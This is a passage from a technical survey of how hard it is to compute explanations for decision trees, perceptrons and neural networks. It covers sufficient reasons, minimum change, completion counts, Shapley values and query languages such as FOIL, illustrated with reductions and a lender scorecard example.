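The AND unit outputs 1 only if all $m$ inputs are 1, because otherwise the sum is at most $m-1$ and the ReLU function returns 0. The OR line uses the fact that at least one input is 1 exactly when not all of them are 0. Where a value has to skip a layer, a $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ unit passes it on unchanged. The last unit accepts if $2x-1\ge 0$, which is true for $x=1$ and false for $x=0$.

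With these parts, a program can turn any logical formula into an equivalent network in polynomial time, so questions that are hard to answer for formulas are also hard for networks. The simplest case is the completion count. When every feature is open, this count equals the number of assignments that satisfy the formula, so #SAT reduces to it.

Barceló and colleagues reduce the coNP-complete problem of whether a formula is true under every assignment to the problem of checking a sufficient reason for a neural network. They build a network that computes the formula and run it on one arbitrary input. If the network rejects the input, the formula is not always true. If the network accepts it, the formula is always true exactly when the partial instance that fixes no features is a sufficient reason.

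Minimum change is hard because of vertex cover, the problem of watching every street in a town with $k$ cameras. Let feature $x_v$ be 1 if there is a camera at junction $v$. For this problem a network with one hidden layer is enough:

$$-\sum_{\text{streets } uv}\mathrm{relu}(1-x_u-x_v)\;\ge\;0.$$

Each unit outputs 1 if no camera watches its street and 0 otherwise, so the network accepts exactly the arrangements that cover every street. If the town has at least one street, the network rejects the input with no cameras. Changing at most $k$ features can turn that rejection into an acceptance exactly when $k$ cameras are enough to cover every street.

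The minimum sufficient reason query is harder still because it has two stages. The task is to decide whether there is a choice of $k$ features that keeps the output the same for every completion. Problems of this form define $\Sigma_2^p$. To prove completeness, Barceló and colleagues use a problem from the complexity theorist Umans. Given a formula that is an OR of several terms, each an AND of conditions such as "$x_1$ is true and $x_5$ is false", the problem is to decide whether at most $k$ of the conditions in the last term are enough to make the whole formula true.

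A direct translation fails because a network's input has a value for every feature, so a short sufficient reason might use features that aren't in the last term. To keep those features from helping, the reduction replaces each of them with $k+1$ copies, writes out the formula $k+1$ times with a different set of copies each time, and requires all the versions to be true. A reason with at most $k$ features can't include copies from all $k+1$ sets, so in at least one version it has to work using only features from the last term.

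### Trees and perceptrons are easy in different ways

Under the usual assumptions about complexity classes, FBDDs and decision trees are strictly more c-interpretable than multilayer perceptrons on all four queries. Perceptrons are strictly more c-interpretable than multilayer perceptrons on three and tie with them on counting completions. These results match the folklore that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. But a class can rank higher on a query that is still intractable for it. For example, finding minimum sufficient reasons is hard for trees, and the theorem shows only that it is harder for networks.

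Networks also could not have turned out to be the easier class to query. A program can translate a tree or an FBDD into a logical circuit, and the circuit into a network, in polynomial time. A perceptron is already a network without hidden layers. Any method that answers a query for all networks therefore answers it for trees and perceptrons too, with at most a polynomial slowdown. The proofs were needed to show that there is a gap between the classes.

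Translating one class into the other doesn't settle how trees and perceptrons rank. A perceptron can't represent the rule "exactly one of these two features", while a tree can with three tests. A fast translation of perceptrons into free binary decision diagrams (FBDDs), which generalize decision trees, would make counting knapsack solutions easy. Neither class is more interpretable overall, because perceptrons rank higher for finding minimum sufficient reasons and trees rank higher for counting completions.

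The proofs show why these two "simple" models differ. A tree divides the inputs into separate groups, one for each leaf, so a program can count inputs by adding up the sizes of the groups. A perceptron places the features on a common scale, so a program can find a shortest reason by sorting them. If a lender must report what share of possible applicants with no savings its model would approve, the table therefore favours a tree. It favours a linear model if the lender must give each applicant the shortest reason that guarantees the decision.

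"Even-if" explanations, which describe how much about an applicant could have been different without changing the decision, are also easier to compute for both classes than for networks. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) shows that finding the largest such difference takes polynomial time for FBDDs and perceptrons and is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons. The method for FBDDs reuses the upward pass for minimum change, replacing the minimum with a maximum. Global queries, which concern a model's behaviour on all inputs, need a separate analysis.

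### Counting with small weights, and approximately

It is surprising that perceptrons and networks tie on completion counts, because a perceptron computes a weighted sum while a network can compute any formula. Barceló and colleagues separated them in two ways, both of which go beyond the comparison in their Definition 1.

One is to require small whole-number weights, for which the table method counts knapsack solutions in polynomial time. Converting the perceptron's count into a knapsack count allows the same method to be used. On the scorecard, an applicant with every feature has nine points and needs five, so the lender accepts anyone whose missing features are worth at most four points. The number of accepted applicants therefore equals the number of selections from items of weight 4, 2, 2 and 1 that fit in a bag with limit 4, which is eight. For networks, counting remains #P-complete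 even with small weights, because the gates above use weights no larger than 2 and constants no larger than the number of inputs.

The other way is to accept an approximate count. For perceptrons, a program can get within any chosen percentage of the true number in time that is polynomial in the size of the model and in $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted relative error. This works even when the weights have many digits and the exact table would be too long. The number of selections that weigh at most $t$ can only grow from 1 to $2^n$ as $t$ increases. If a program records only the points where this number has grown by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, it needs about $\log_{1+\varepsilon}2^n$ entries, however large the weights are. For a hundred items and an error of 1 per cent, that is about 7,000 entries, where an exact table might need a trillion columns. (A full algorithm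 has to use a finer grid, because errors build up as it adds items.)

The first methods of this kind were randomised. *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions* (2010) gave one that needs no randomness. *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack* (Jin, Park and Saha, 2026) reduced the deterministic running time from about $n^{2.5}$ to about $n^{2.4}$ for a fixed error, while the best randomised method takes about $n^{1.5}$.

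No comparable method exists for neural networks unless NP equals RP, the class of yes/no problems that a randomised program can solve in polynomial time without ever giving a false yes. An estimate within 50 per cent of the true count is zero exactly when the count is zero. For a network built from a formula, such an estimate would therefore solve SAT, the problem of deciding whether the formula has a satisfying assignment.

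These refinements matter more in practice than the tie does. A lender who wants to know an approval rate would hardly care about the difference between 87.5 and 87.4 per cent. A linear model is tractable for that purpose, so the #P-complete entry in the table makes it look worse than it is.

### Shallow and deep networks

Ordinary complexity classes do not support another part of the folklore, that deep networks, which have many layers, are less interpretable than shallow ones. Minimum change is already NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer, such as the vertex cover network above. Barceló and colleagues report that all their hardness results for networks hold with a small, fixed number of layers. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that a basic problem in network verification, deciding whether any permitted input leads to an output within a given range, is NP-hard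 even for networks with one layer and one output.

To find a difference, Barceló and colleagues turn to parameterised complexity and treat the number of changed features, $k$, as the parameter. This does not make shallow networks easy. Consider the clique problem, with one feature per guest and the network

$$\sum_{\text{acquainted pairs } uv}\mathrm{relu}(x_u+x_v-1)\;\ge\;\tfrac{k(k-1)}{2}.$$

The left side counts the acquainted pairs among the chosen guests. If $k$ is at least two and the input starts with nobody chosen, changing at most $k$ features can make the network accept exactly when the party has $k$ guests who all know each other. Minimum change is therefore W[1]-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer, and presumably not fixed-parameter tractable. It is harder still for deeper networks.

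Barceló and colleagues compare the models using a hierarchy of complexity classes called W(Maj)[1], W(Maj)[2] and so on. These classes are defined using circuits of majority gates, each of which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The standard problem is to decide whether a circuit accepts some input with exactly $k$ ones. The level in the hierarchy depends on how many large gates (gates with many inputs) a path from an input to the output may contain.

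Majority gates are close relatives of ReLU units. If $s$ of a gate's $m$ inputs are 1, its output is

$$\mathrm{relu}\big(s-\lfloor m/2\rfloor\big)-\mathrm{relu}\big(s-\lfloor m/2\rfloor-1\big),$$

so a network can imitate a majority circuit with one layer for each layer of gates. This gives a lower limit on how hard networks of a certain depth are. For an upper limit, Barceló and colleagues go the other way and replace each ReLU unit by a bank of threshold units. If a unit's value is a whole number no larger than $S$, then $S$ threshold units can represent it, with the first switching on at 1, the next at 2, and so on. A known theorem then converts threshold units into majority gates at the cost of one extra layer.

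The bank has to stay reasonably small, so the result covers only *restricted* networks, in which the number of digits in each weight and constant grows at most logarithmically with the number of units. Networks used in practice satisfy this mild condition because their weights have a fixed number of digits.

For restricted networks with $3t+3$ layers, the minimum change query is hard for W(Maj)[$t$] and belongs to W(Maj)[$3t+7$]. These bounds are far apart, so they rank networks only when the depths differ greatly. With $t=1$, the query for 6-layer networks belongs to W(Maj)[10]. For the query to be provably harder on deeper networks, it must be hard for W(Maj)[11], which means $t=11$ and 36 layers. Networks with 6 layers are therefore strictly more c-interpretable than networks with 36 layers with respect to minimum change. The next such pair is 9 and 45 layers.

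This conclusion assumes that each level of the W(Maj) hierarchy is strictly larger than the one before. Researchers know less about this hierarchy than about the standard one. *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice* (2014) reports that W(Maj)[1] equals W[1], but that from the second level on, researchers knew only that W(Maj)[$t$] contains W[$t$], not whether the reverse holds.

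Even with the assumption, the theorem implies very little about any two real networks, though it is evidence that depth can matter in principle. It compares whole classes of networks, and a class of deep networks includes easy ones. For example, adding 30 layers of units that pass their values on unchanged turns a 6-layer network into a 36-layer network that computes the same function. The theorem also doesn't show that an auditor would need more time for the deeper of two networks. At either depth, the obvious method is to try every set of at most $k$ features, which takes roughly $n^k$ runs of the network, and the theorem doesn't establish how much faster the best method for 6 layers could be.

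Later work ties hardness to depth more closely, but for a different question. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) asks whether the output of a network with real-valued inputs is ever positive. With the number of input features as the parameter, it proves that the problem is W[$\ell-1$]-hard for networks with $\ell$ layers, so each additional layer raises the lower limit by one level. This does not rank two layers above three, because Definition 1 also needs an upper limit for the shallower class, and the paper's upper limit for two layers is W[P], which contains every level of the W hierarchy. The hardness result also depends on real-valued inputs. With $d$ yes/no features there are only $2^d$ inputs to try, which makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable at any depth.

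Questions about a neural network can also be computationally hard to answer when the network is narrow. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study networks with a single real-valued input, any number of layers and only a few units in each. Deciding whether some input produces a given output takes polynomial time with one unit per layer and is NP-complete with four. Three units are enough for NP-completeness if the input must be a number whose base-4 digits are all 1 or 3, with each digit encoding the value of one variable in a formula. A weighted sum of $n$ yes/no features can produce exactly these numbers, so the hardness result for width three also applies to the kind of network that Barceló and colleagues study.

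## How the ranking changes with the question asked

In the four queries used to compare trees, perceptrons and networks, every combination of features counts as a possible input. Three of the queries concern a single input, and the two about sufficient reasons require the reason to guarantee the model's output. Later papers changed these conditions one at a time, and the ranking of the model classes changed as a result.

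### From one applicant to all applicants

An auditor may care more about which features the scorecard uses at all than about why the lender accepted one applicant. Bassan and colleagues define a *global sufficient reason* as a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every input, which means that any two inputs that agree on those features get the same output.

For the scorecard, the only global sufficient reason is the full set of four features, because each feature decides some application. Being an existing customer, for example, is worth one point, which lifts an applicant with a steady income and nothing else from four points to the required five. If the lender raises the pass mark to six, that point never makes a difference, because the other features are worth four, two and two points and can't total exactly five. The minimum global sufficient reason is then income, savings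 and a guarantor, although being an existing customer still earns a point.

A model has only one subset-minimal global sufficient reason. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be two global sufficient reasons, and take any inputs $x$ and $z$ that agree on the features the two sets share. Some input $y$ then matches $x$ on $S_1$ and $z$ on $S_2$. The model therefore gives all three inputs the same output, so the shared features are also a global sufficient reason. This means a program that drops unneeded features ends with the same set regardless of the order in which it drops them. That set contains exactly the features that, when changed alone, change the output for at least one input.

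Local reasons are far more numerous than global ones. If a model accepts anyone with at least 10 of 20 features, an applicant with all 20 has 184,756 minimum sufficient reasons, one for each choice of ten features. The local query is hard for trees because, unlike the global query, it requires searching through such candidates.

To check whether a set of features is a global reason in a tree, a program compares every pair of leaves with opposite outputs. If the paths to two such leaves don't conflict on any feature in the set, then two applicants, one at each leaf, can agree on the whole set and still get different decisions. The set is therefore sufficient exactly when every pair conflicts on at least one feature in it. The number of pairs is at most the square of the number of leaves, so the check takes polynomial time. Repeating it while dropping features finds the smallest sufficient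 set.

Perceptrons lose their advantage on global queries. When a program explains one decision, it can use the applicant's values to calculate how far each open feature could lower the total. A global query doesn't include these values, so to find out whether a one-point feature ever matters, the program has to determine whether some selection of the other features totals exactly one point less than the pass mark. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues use it to prove that checking a global sufficient reason and finding a minimum one are both coNP-complete for perceptrons.

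| Minimum sufficient reason | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one input | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| For all inputs | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

So the order of trees and perceptrons reverses. For a question about one applicant, perceptrons rank above trees, and trees above networks. For a question about all applicants, trees rank first and perceptrons tie with networks, so hidden layers no longer affect the complexity class.

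The hardness result for the perceptron depends on weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, the knapsack table quickly shows which totals the other features can reach, and the query becomes easy. The global query is also very strict, because a feature belongs to the reason if it decides the output for even one of the $2^n$ inputs. For many models the answer will be the full list of features, from which an auditor learns almost nothing.

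### From certain to probable reasons

Allowing exceptions makes the definition of a sufficient reason less strict. For a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, a *$\delta$-sufficient reason* for an input fixes some of its features so that at least a fraction $\delta$ of the completions get the same output as the input. With $\delta=1$ this is an ordinary sufficient reason. For the applicant with all four features, income alone is a $\tfrac78$-sufficient reason, but an ordinary sufficient reason needs two features.

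Allowing a small chance of error can make a reason much shorter. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give the example of a linear model with 1,000 features. The first feature is worth 1,000 points, each of the others is worth one, and the pass mark is 1,250. For an input with every feature, a reason that guarantees acceptance must include the first feature and 250 others. If only the first feature is fixed and the rest are random, the model still accepts with a probability above 0.999999, because about half of the other 999 features will be present.

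Reasons that guarantee a decision are easy to shorten because adding more of the applicant's features can't undo the guarantee. But when a reason only makes a decision probable, adding a feature can lower the probability. For example, the scorecard accepts half of all possible applicants, but only three eighths of those without a guarantor. For an accepted applicant who has an income and savings but no guarantor, fixing only the missing guarantor therefore lowers the probability of acceptance from one half to three eighths.

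The real difficulty comes from features that a program can drop together but not separately. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* illustrates this with a small tree, which amounts to the rule "reject exactly when two of the three features are present". For the input with all three features, the share of completions that the tree accepts is:

- 1 with all three features fixed
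- $\tfrac12$ with any two fixed
- $\tfrac12$ with any one fixed
- $\tfrac58$ with none fixed.

If $\delta=\tfrac58$, a program that drops one feature at a time stops immediately and keeps all three, although fixing none of them would be enough.

Dropping one feature at a time works in trees for reasons that are certain, but fails for those that are only probable. The same paper proves that, when $\delta$ is part of the input, no polynomial-time method can find a subset-minimal probable reason in a tree unless P = NP. The proof starts from formulas made of clauses, each an OR of two conditions. Given values for some of the variables, it is NP-hard to decide whether any of those values can be left to chance without lowering the expected number of true clauses. The proof then builds a tree that accepts a share of completions equal to the expected share of true clauses, so choosing which features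 to leave open is just as hard. Dropping one feature at a time still works for *monotone* trees, in which gaining a feature never turns an acceptance into a rejection, and it would work for the scorecard's tree.

Linear models have the opposite problem. Ranking the features by importance still identifies the best set of each size, as long as every open feature is equally likely to be present or absent. But a program can't efficiently compute the exact probability that a set achieves, because that requires counting completions. So the size of the smallest $\delta$-sufficient reason can't be computed efficiently for linear models either, unless counting problems in #P have polynomial-time solutions.

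Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this by letting $\delta$ shift slightly. A customer who asks for a 95 per cent reason would hardly mind one that holds for 94.9997 per cent of similar applicants. Their method picks a threshold at random between $\delta-\varepsilon$ and $\delta+\varepsilon$, estimates the probabilities by sampling completions, and returns the shortest list of top-ranked features that reaches the threshold. Sampling can't reliably show whether a probability reaches the threshold when the two are almost equal, but a random threshold is unlikely to be that close to any of the probabilities. For $d$ features and a failure probability of $\gamma$, the running time is roughly proportional to $d/(\varepsilon^2\gamma^2)$.

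The same tolerance doesn't help with trees, because the hard part is finding the right set of features, not computing its probability. The hardness result in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* still applies when $\delta$ can shift, unless SAT has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, meaning one only somewhat slower than polynomial. Linear models therefore rank above trees for finding short, nearly exact probable reasons, but below them for computing the probabilities.

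### Probable reasons for all inputs

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) combines the two changes. It treats finding local or global, certain or probable reasons as one task, finding a small set $S$ whose value $v(S)$ is at least $\delta$. For a global reason, $v(S)$ is the probability that another input agreeing with $x$ on $S$ gets the same output as $x$, averaged over inputs $x$ from some distribution.

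Averaging restores the missing property, so $v(S)$ never falls when $S$ grows. A short calculation explains this for yes/no outputs. Group the inputs by their values on $S$, and let $p$ be the share of a group that the model accepts. Two random members of the group get the same output with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

Fixing another feature splits each group in two. Since this expression is convex in $p$, its average over the two parts is at least its value for the whole group. In the three-feature example, the averages with zero, one, two and three features fixed are $\tfrac{17}{32}$, $\tfrac{18}{32}$, $\tfrac{20}{32}$ and 1. The dip that made the one-at-a-time method fail for the input with all three features does not appear in these averages, because gains on other inputs outweigh it.

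Dropping features one at a time therefore always ends at a subset-minimal global reason, and the method is fast whenever a program can compute $v(S)$ quickly, as it can for decision trees with independent features. When $\delta$ is below 1, the uniqueness that helped in the certain case is lost. A model may then have exponentially many subset-minimal global reasons, and one of them may be much larger than the smallest.

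When the distribution is a fixed dataset, a program can find a subset-minimal global reason in polynomial time for any model that is quick to run, including a neural network. It runs the model once on each row, groups the rows by their values on $S$, and counts. The corresponding task for a single input remains intractable for neural networks and tree ensembles, unless P = NP.

This helps anyone who has to summarise a network's behaviour on past cases, but it reveals little about the network itself. After the first pass, the program works only with a list of rows and outputs, and it would do the same work if a tree had produced them. The query has become easy because answering it no longer requires looking inside the model, much as queries about truth tables are easy. It is equally easy for all models that are quick to run. Also, a set of features that settles decisions with probability 0.95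 on average may settle very little for a particular applicant.

### From reasons to scores

Many explanation tools give each feature a score instead of picking out a set. The most common scores come from the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among the players who earned it. Here the players are the features of an input $x$. Let $v(S)$ now be the model's expected output when the features in $S$ have the values they have in $x$ and the others are random. The score of feature $i$ is

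$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

This is the change in the expected output from revealing feature $i$, averaged over all orders of revealing the features one by one.

For the applicant with all four features, and with every completion equally likely, income scores $\tfrac14$ and each of the other features scores $\tfrac1{12}$. Savings earn twice as many points as being an existing customer, but the two get the same score because the scores depend on the lender's decisions, not on the points. The lender accepts anyone with an income and at least one other feature, or with all three of the others.

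The four scores add up to $\tfrac12$, which is the output for this applicant, 1, minus the average output, $\tfrac12$. The scores add up in this way for every model, and *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to show when they are hard to compute. Anyone who has all the scores can work out the average output, and from it the number of accepted inputs, which for the scorecard is $16\times(1-\tfrac12)=8$. Counting accepted inputs is #P-hard for perceptrons, so computing Shapley values is too. For decision trees and FBDDs, the paper gives a polynomial-time method that works whenever the features are independent.

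Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that, with independent features, Shapley values are never harder to compute than average outputs. The formula seems to need $v(S)$ for exponentially many sets, but sets of the same size have the same weight, so the sums over each size are enough. Let $v_k$ be the sum of $v(S)$ over all sets of $k$ features, for an input with every feature. If each feature's probability of being present rises from $p$ to $(p+z)/(1+z)$, the new average output $E_z$ satisfies

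$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k v_k=(1+z)^n E_z.$$

Computing $E_z$ for $n+1$ values of $z$ gives $n+1$ linear equations, which determine all the sums. Doing this once with the feature of interest present and once with it absent gives that feature's score.

Trees therefore rank above perceptrons for Shapley values, as they do for completion counts. But this advantage disappears if the model returns the total number of points instead of a decision, because each score is then the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Our applicant's scores become 2, 1, 1 and $\tfrac12$, which are easy to work out by hand. Van den Broeck and colleagues confirm that, among models called linear, Shapley values are tractable for linear regression but #P-hard for logistic regression, which turns the same kind of weighted sum into a probability.

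The choice of distribution matters at least as much. Suppose most people with a steady income also have savings, and an applicant's steady income is known but their savings are not. The *conditional* version of the Shapley value fills in the savings by averaging over people with a steady income, the *interventional* version draws the value from the whole population, and the *baseline* version copies it from one reference applicant. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the distribution is a dataset, the interventional and baseline versions take polynomial time for trees and linear regression, while the conditional version is NP-hard. For several kinds of neural network, even the baseline version is hard.

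Uncertainty about the distribution can also make the range of a tree's possible scores hard to compute. If a lender knows only a range for each feature's probability, finding the highest score a feature could have is NP-hard for decision trees, according to *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024).

### From all inputs to realistic ones

A sufficient reason has to hold for every completion, including ones that would never occur. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) describes a decision tree that sorts small images into zeros and ones. A few pixels may settle the answer for every image of a zero or a one, but still fail as a sufficient reason because the tree's answer changes when the other pixels are filled in some other way, perhaps with part of a cat. Such completions don't help explain how the tree treats digits.

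Amir and colleagues address this by excluding unrealistic inputs. They add a second model, $\pi$, which outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for the rest, and change each query so that only inputs with $\pi=1$ count. This can shorten explanations. For example, the scorecard approves every applicant with a steady income except those who have nothing else in their favor. If no real applicant is like that, a steady income alone becomes a sufficient reason for approval.

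Recognising realistic inputs is often harder than classifying them, so the second model may have to be a neural network. Explaining a tree or a perceptron is then as hard as explaining a network. Minimum change becomes NP-complete for both, finding a minimum sufficient reason becomes $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, and counting completions is #P-complete.

The proof turns the problem of finding the minimum change for a network $g$ at an input $x$ into a problem about a simple model. The simple model is a tree that accepts $x$ and rejects everything else, which needs only one test per feature. An input counts as realistic exactly when $g$ gives it a different output from the one it gives $x$. Every realistic input therefore changes the tree's output, so the nearest realistic change for the tree is the minimum change for the network. The argument also works for perceptrons, because a perceptron can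 accept a single input and reject all others.

The tree itself is as simple as before, and the difficulty comes from the second model, which describes the inputs that are realistic. But the tree's simplicity doesn't help someone who wants an explanation about realistic cases, because that explanation depends on both models. The theorem covers the worst case for the second model, and some networks that recognise realistic inputs may be easy to reason about.

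The result changes if the second model is as simple as the first. Two trees can be combined into one of manageable size by attaching a copy of the second to each leaf of the first, so the queries are no harder than before. Perceptrons don't combine in this way. Amir and colleagues prove that minimum change, which is easy for a perceptron alone, becomes NP-complete when another perceptron determines which inputs are realistic. One perceptron can require a total of at least some number and the other at most that number. Together they require an exact total, which is the subset-sum problem again. Minimum change is therefore easy for both trees and perceptrons when every input counts, but only for trees when a second model of the same class determines which inputs are realistic.

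A lender could avoid the second model by treating its past applicants as the only realistic inputs. Finding a minimum change is then easy for any model that is quick to run, because a program can search the records for the most similar applicant who got a different decision. But finding a minimum sufficient reason becomes NP-hard even for perceptrons, because the program has to find the fewest features that distinguish the applicant from everyone in the records who got a different decision. This is a form of the set cover problem, which involves covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

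### What a comparison has to state

Anyone who claims that one class of models is computationally more interpretable than another has to specify the query and whether it concerns one input or all of them. They also have to specify whether the answer must be certain, how much error is allowed, which inputs count, and what identifies those inputs. For scores, they must specify whether the output is a decision or a number. If P and NP differ, "linear models are more interpretable than trees" is true for finding the shortest certain reason behind one decision, but false for listing the features that a model never uses. Without these details, the claim is neither true nor false under the computational definition, though some researchers have looked for definitions that don't depend on a query.

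The ranking also depends on which linear models are included. Linear models with small whole-number weights, as on a scorecard, tie with decision trees on global reasons, exact probabilities and Shapley values with independent features, while the class of all linear models ranks below trees on those three. The small-weight models still rank above trees for the shortest certain reason behind one decision.

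## Other formal definitions of interpretability

Under c-interpretability, the ranking of model classes depends on the query. Several groups have looked for definitions that give one overall judgment. Some measure how hard it is to answer a long list of questions, or a language of them, rather than a single question. Others ignore computing time and measure the length of explanations, or how well a small decision tree can imitate the model.

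### Counting tractable questions

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, define the *computational intelligibility* of a model class as the set of queries, from a fixed list, that a program can answer in polynomial time for every model in the class. Their list has nine queries. Three concern a single input:

- list its minimum-cardinality explanations, which are the inputs that get the same output with as few features present as possible, using only features present in the original
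- find one subset-minimal sufficient reason
- list the nearest inputs that get a different output.

Six concern all the inputs with a given output, such as all the applicants whom a lender's model accepts:

- count them
- list them
- decide whether a given combination of feature values is mandatory or forbidden among them
- decide whether a feature is irrelevant to membership
- decide whether gaining (or losing) a feature can ever remove an input from the group
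- find how far the most distant member is from a given prototype.

Some of these lists can be exponentially long, so a program passes if it takes only polynomial time between one answer and the next.

Decision trees pass all nine. If P and NP differ, DNF formulas, decision lists, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network pass none. They all fail because they can represent logical formulas. A random forest, for example, is a set of trees that decides by majority vote. Suppose a formula requires $k$ clauses to be true, each an OR of simple conditions. A program can make one small tree per clause and add $k-1$ trees that always reject. The forest then has $2k-1$ trees and accepts only if all $k$ clause trees accept, so determining whether it accepts any input means solving SAT.

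A *decision list* is a sequence of rules in which the first rule that applies determines the output, such as "if there are debts and no income, reject; otherwise, if there is a guarantor, accept; otherwise reject". It can represent the same formula using one rule for each clause, which rejects if every condition in the clause fails, followed by a final rule that accepts.

A *DNF formula* accepts an input if at least one of several combinations of conditions holds. It is easy to find an applicant the formula accepts, but NP-hard to find one it rejects. Audemard and colleagues require each query to be tractable for both outputs. Decision trees don't have this asymmetry, because swapping the labels on the leaves turns a question about rejection into one about acceptance.

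Trees pass every explanation query on the list even though finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-hard for them, because the list doesn't include that query. In a minimum-cardinality explanation, the features left out are absent, whereas in a sufficient reason they can be present or absent. For example, if a rule accepts applicants who have both or neither of two features, the minimum-cardinality explanation for an applicant with both is the applicant with neither, but the only sufficient reason fixes both features. In a tree, an upward pass like the one for minimum change finds minimum-cardinality explanations, but not minimum sufficient reasons. The two notions coincide for accepted applicants if gaining a feature never turns an acceptance into a rejection, as on the scorecard.

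The method comes from Darwiche and Marquis's 2002 knowledge compilation map. Audemard and colleagues derive most of their results for trees by combining operations like those the map lists. To check whether a feature is irrelevant, for instance, a program can fix it at 1 in one copy of the tree and at 0 in another, then test whether the copies are equivalent. But the count of nine leaves out the map's comparison of sizes, so full truth tables would also pass every query.

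A model class's score also depends on which queries are on the list. Adding a query for minimum sufficient reasons would lower the trees' score from nine out of nine to nine out of ten. The study leaves out perceptrons because it covers only classes that can represent every yes/no function. Ranking a perceptron's features by importance is enough to answer six of the nine queries. The other three, about counting, irrelevance and the effect of gaining a feature, lead to knapsack and subset-sum problems when the weights have many digits, but scorecards with small whole-number weights pass all nine.

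Passing a complexity test may also be weaker evidence of interpretability than it seems. A program can quickly find one subset-minimal reason for a tree's decision, but in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) report that one image of a handwritten digit has more than 482 billion such reasons, some of which differ on many pixels. They suggest also reporting the features that appear in every reason and those that appear in at least one, and prove that a program can find both sets in polynomial time.

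### Every question a logic can express

A query language makes the choice of queries less arbitrary. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* defines one called FOIL, which is first-order logic about partial instances. Its two basic statements are "the model accepts the full input $x$" and "$y$ agrees with $x$ wherever $x$ has a value". Users combine these with "and", "not", "there is" and "for all". For example, a formula for detecting bias is true when two applicants match on every unprotected feature but get different decisions. A model has no such pair exactly when its unprotected features form a global sufficient reason, so checking that there is none is easy for trees and coNP-complete for perceptrons.

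Requiring every FOIL query to be tractable is too strict a definition of interpretability to separate decision trees from neural networks. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove that for each level of the polynomial hierarchy, some fixed FOIL query is hard for that level on decision trees. The same must be true of neural networks, because a program can translate trees into networks. No FOIL query goes beyond the hierarchy on any model that is quick to run.

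A restricted version, which allows "there is" but not "for all", does separate them. It adds ready-made statements that an input is complete, or that the model accepts (or rejects) every completion of a partial instance. Every query in this fragment takes polynomial time for decision trees and, as the appendix to *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* shows, for perceptrons. This isn't true of networks, since even "there is an input that the model accepts" is as hard as SAT. To test whether every query takes polynomial time for a class, it is enough to check two queries. The first is whether some extension of a partial instance guarantees acceptance without conflicting with either of two other partial instances, and the second is the same for rejection. A prototype answered each of 60 random queries in at most 2.5 seconds on trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 350 features.

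FOIL is too expressive in some respects, but Arenas and colleagues prove that no FOIL formula defines a minimum sufficient reason, even on decision trees. Suppose a model accepts any applicant who has all of the first $n$ features or all of the last $p$. An applicant with every feature has two subset-minimal reasons, one for each block, and the smaller block is the minimum. But a formula with a fixed number of quantifiers can't distinguish a long block from one that is a single feature longer.

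The language ExplAIner adds a predicate for comparing how many features two partial instances fix. This makes it easy to define a minimum sufficient reason for $x$ as a sufficient reason $y$ such that no partial instance fixing fewer features is also a sufficient reason for $x$. To keep formulas from becoming too hard to evaluate, ExplAIner limits how many times they can alternate between "there is" and "for all".

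If a program can quickly check, for any model in a class, whether all completions of a partial instance get the same output, then it can evaluate any fixed ExplAIner query on that class with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver. A related language, Opt-FOIL, is for finding explanations instead of checking proposed ones, and its queries take a polynomial number of calls. Trees and perceptrons allow this quick check, but networks don't, because the check is coNP-complete for them.

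This standard is more lenient than polynomial time. Under it, the difficulty of computing minimum sufficient reasons no longer counts against trees, and the contrast between trees and perceptrons largely disappears. Arenas and colleagues defend the standard on the grounds that tree-based models are often moderately sized and that SAT solvers have handled such models well.

### Short explanations for every decision

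A program can quickly produce an explanation that is too long for people to read. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) therefore separates *explainability*, whether a program can find explanations efficiently, from *interpretability*, whether short explanations exist. It defines a classifier as interpretable at length $k$ if every input, accepted or rejected, has a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features. A family of models is interpretable if one constant $k$ works for all its members.

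A tree of depth $k$ qualifies because the tests on an input's path form a sufficient reason, and no path has more than $k$ tests. The scorecard qualifies at $k=3$ because every decision has a sufficient reason of at most three features, the longest being the presence or absence of all three features other than income. Yet any tree for the scorecard needs depth 4. The gap can be larger, as with a majority vote among $2k-1$ features, which is interpretable at length $k$ but needs a tree of depth $2k-1$.

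Short reasons also guarantee short counterfactuals. To reverse a decision, we can take any input with the opposite output and copy the values in its short reason into the original input. This changes at most $k$ features. The converse fails for the rule "accept if an even number of features are present", where changing any one feature reverses the decision but a reason must include all $n$ features.

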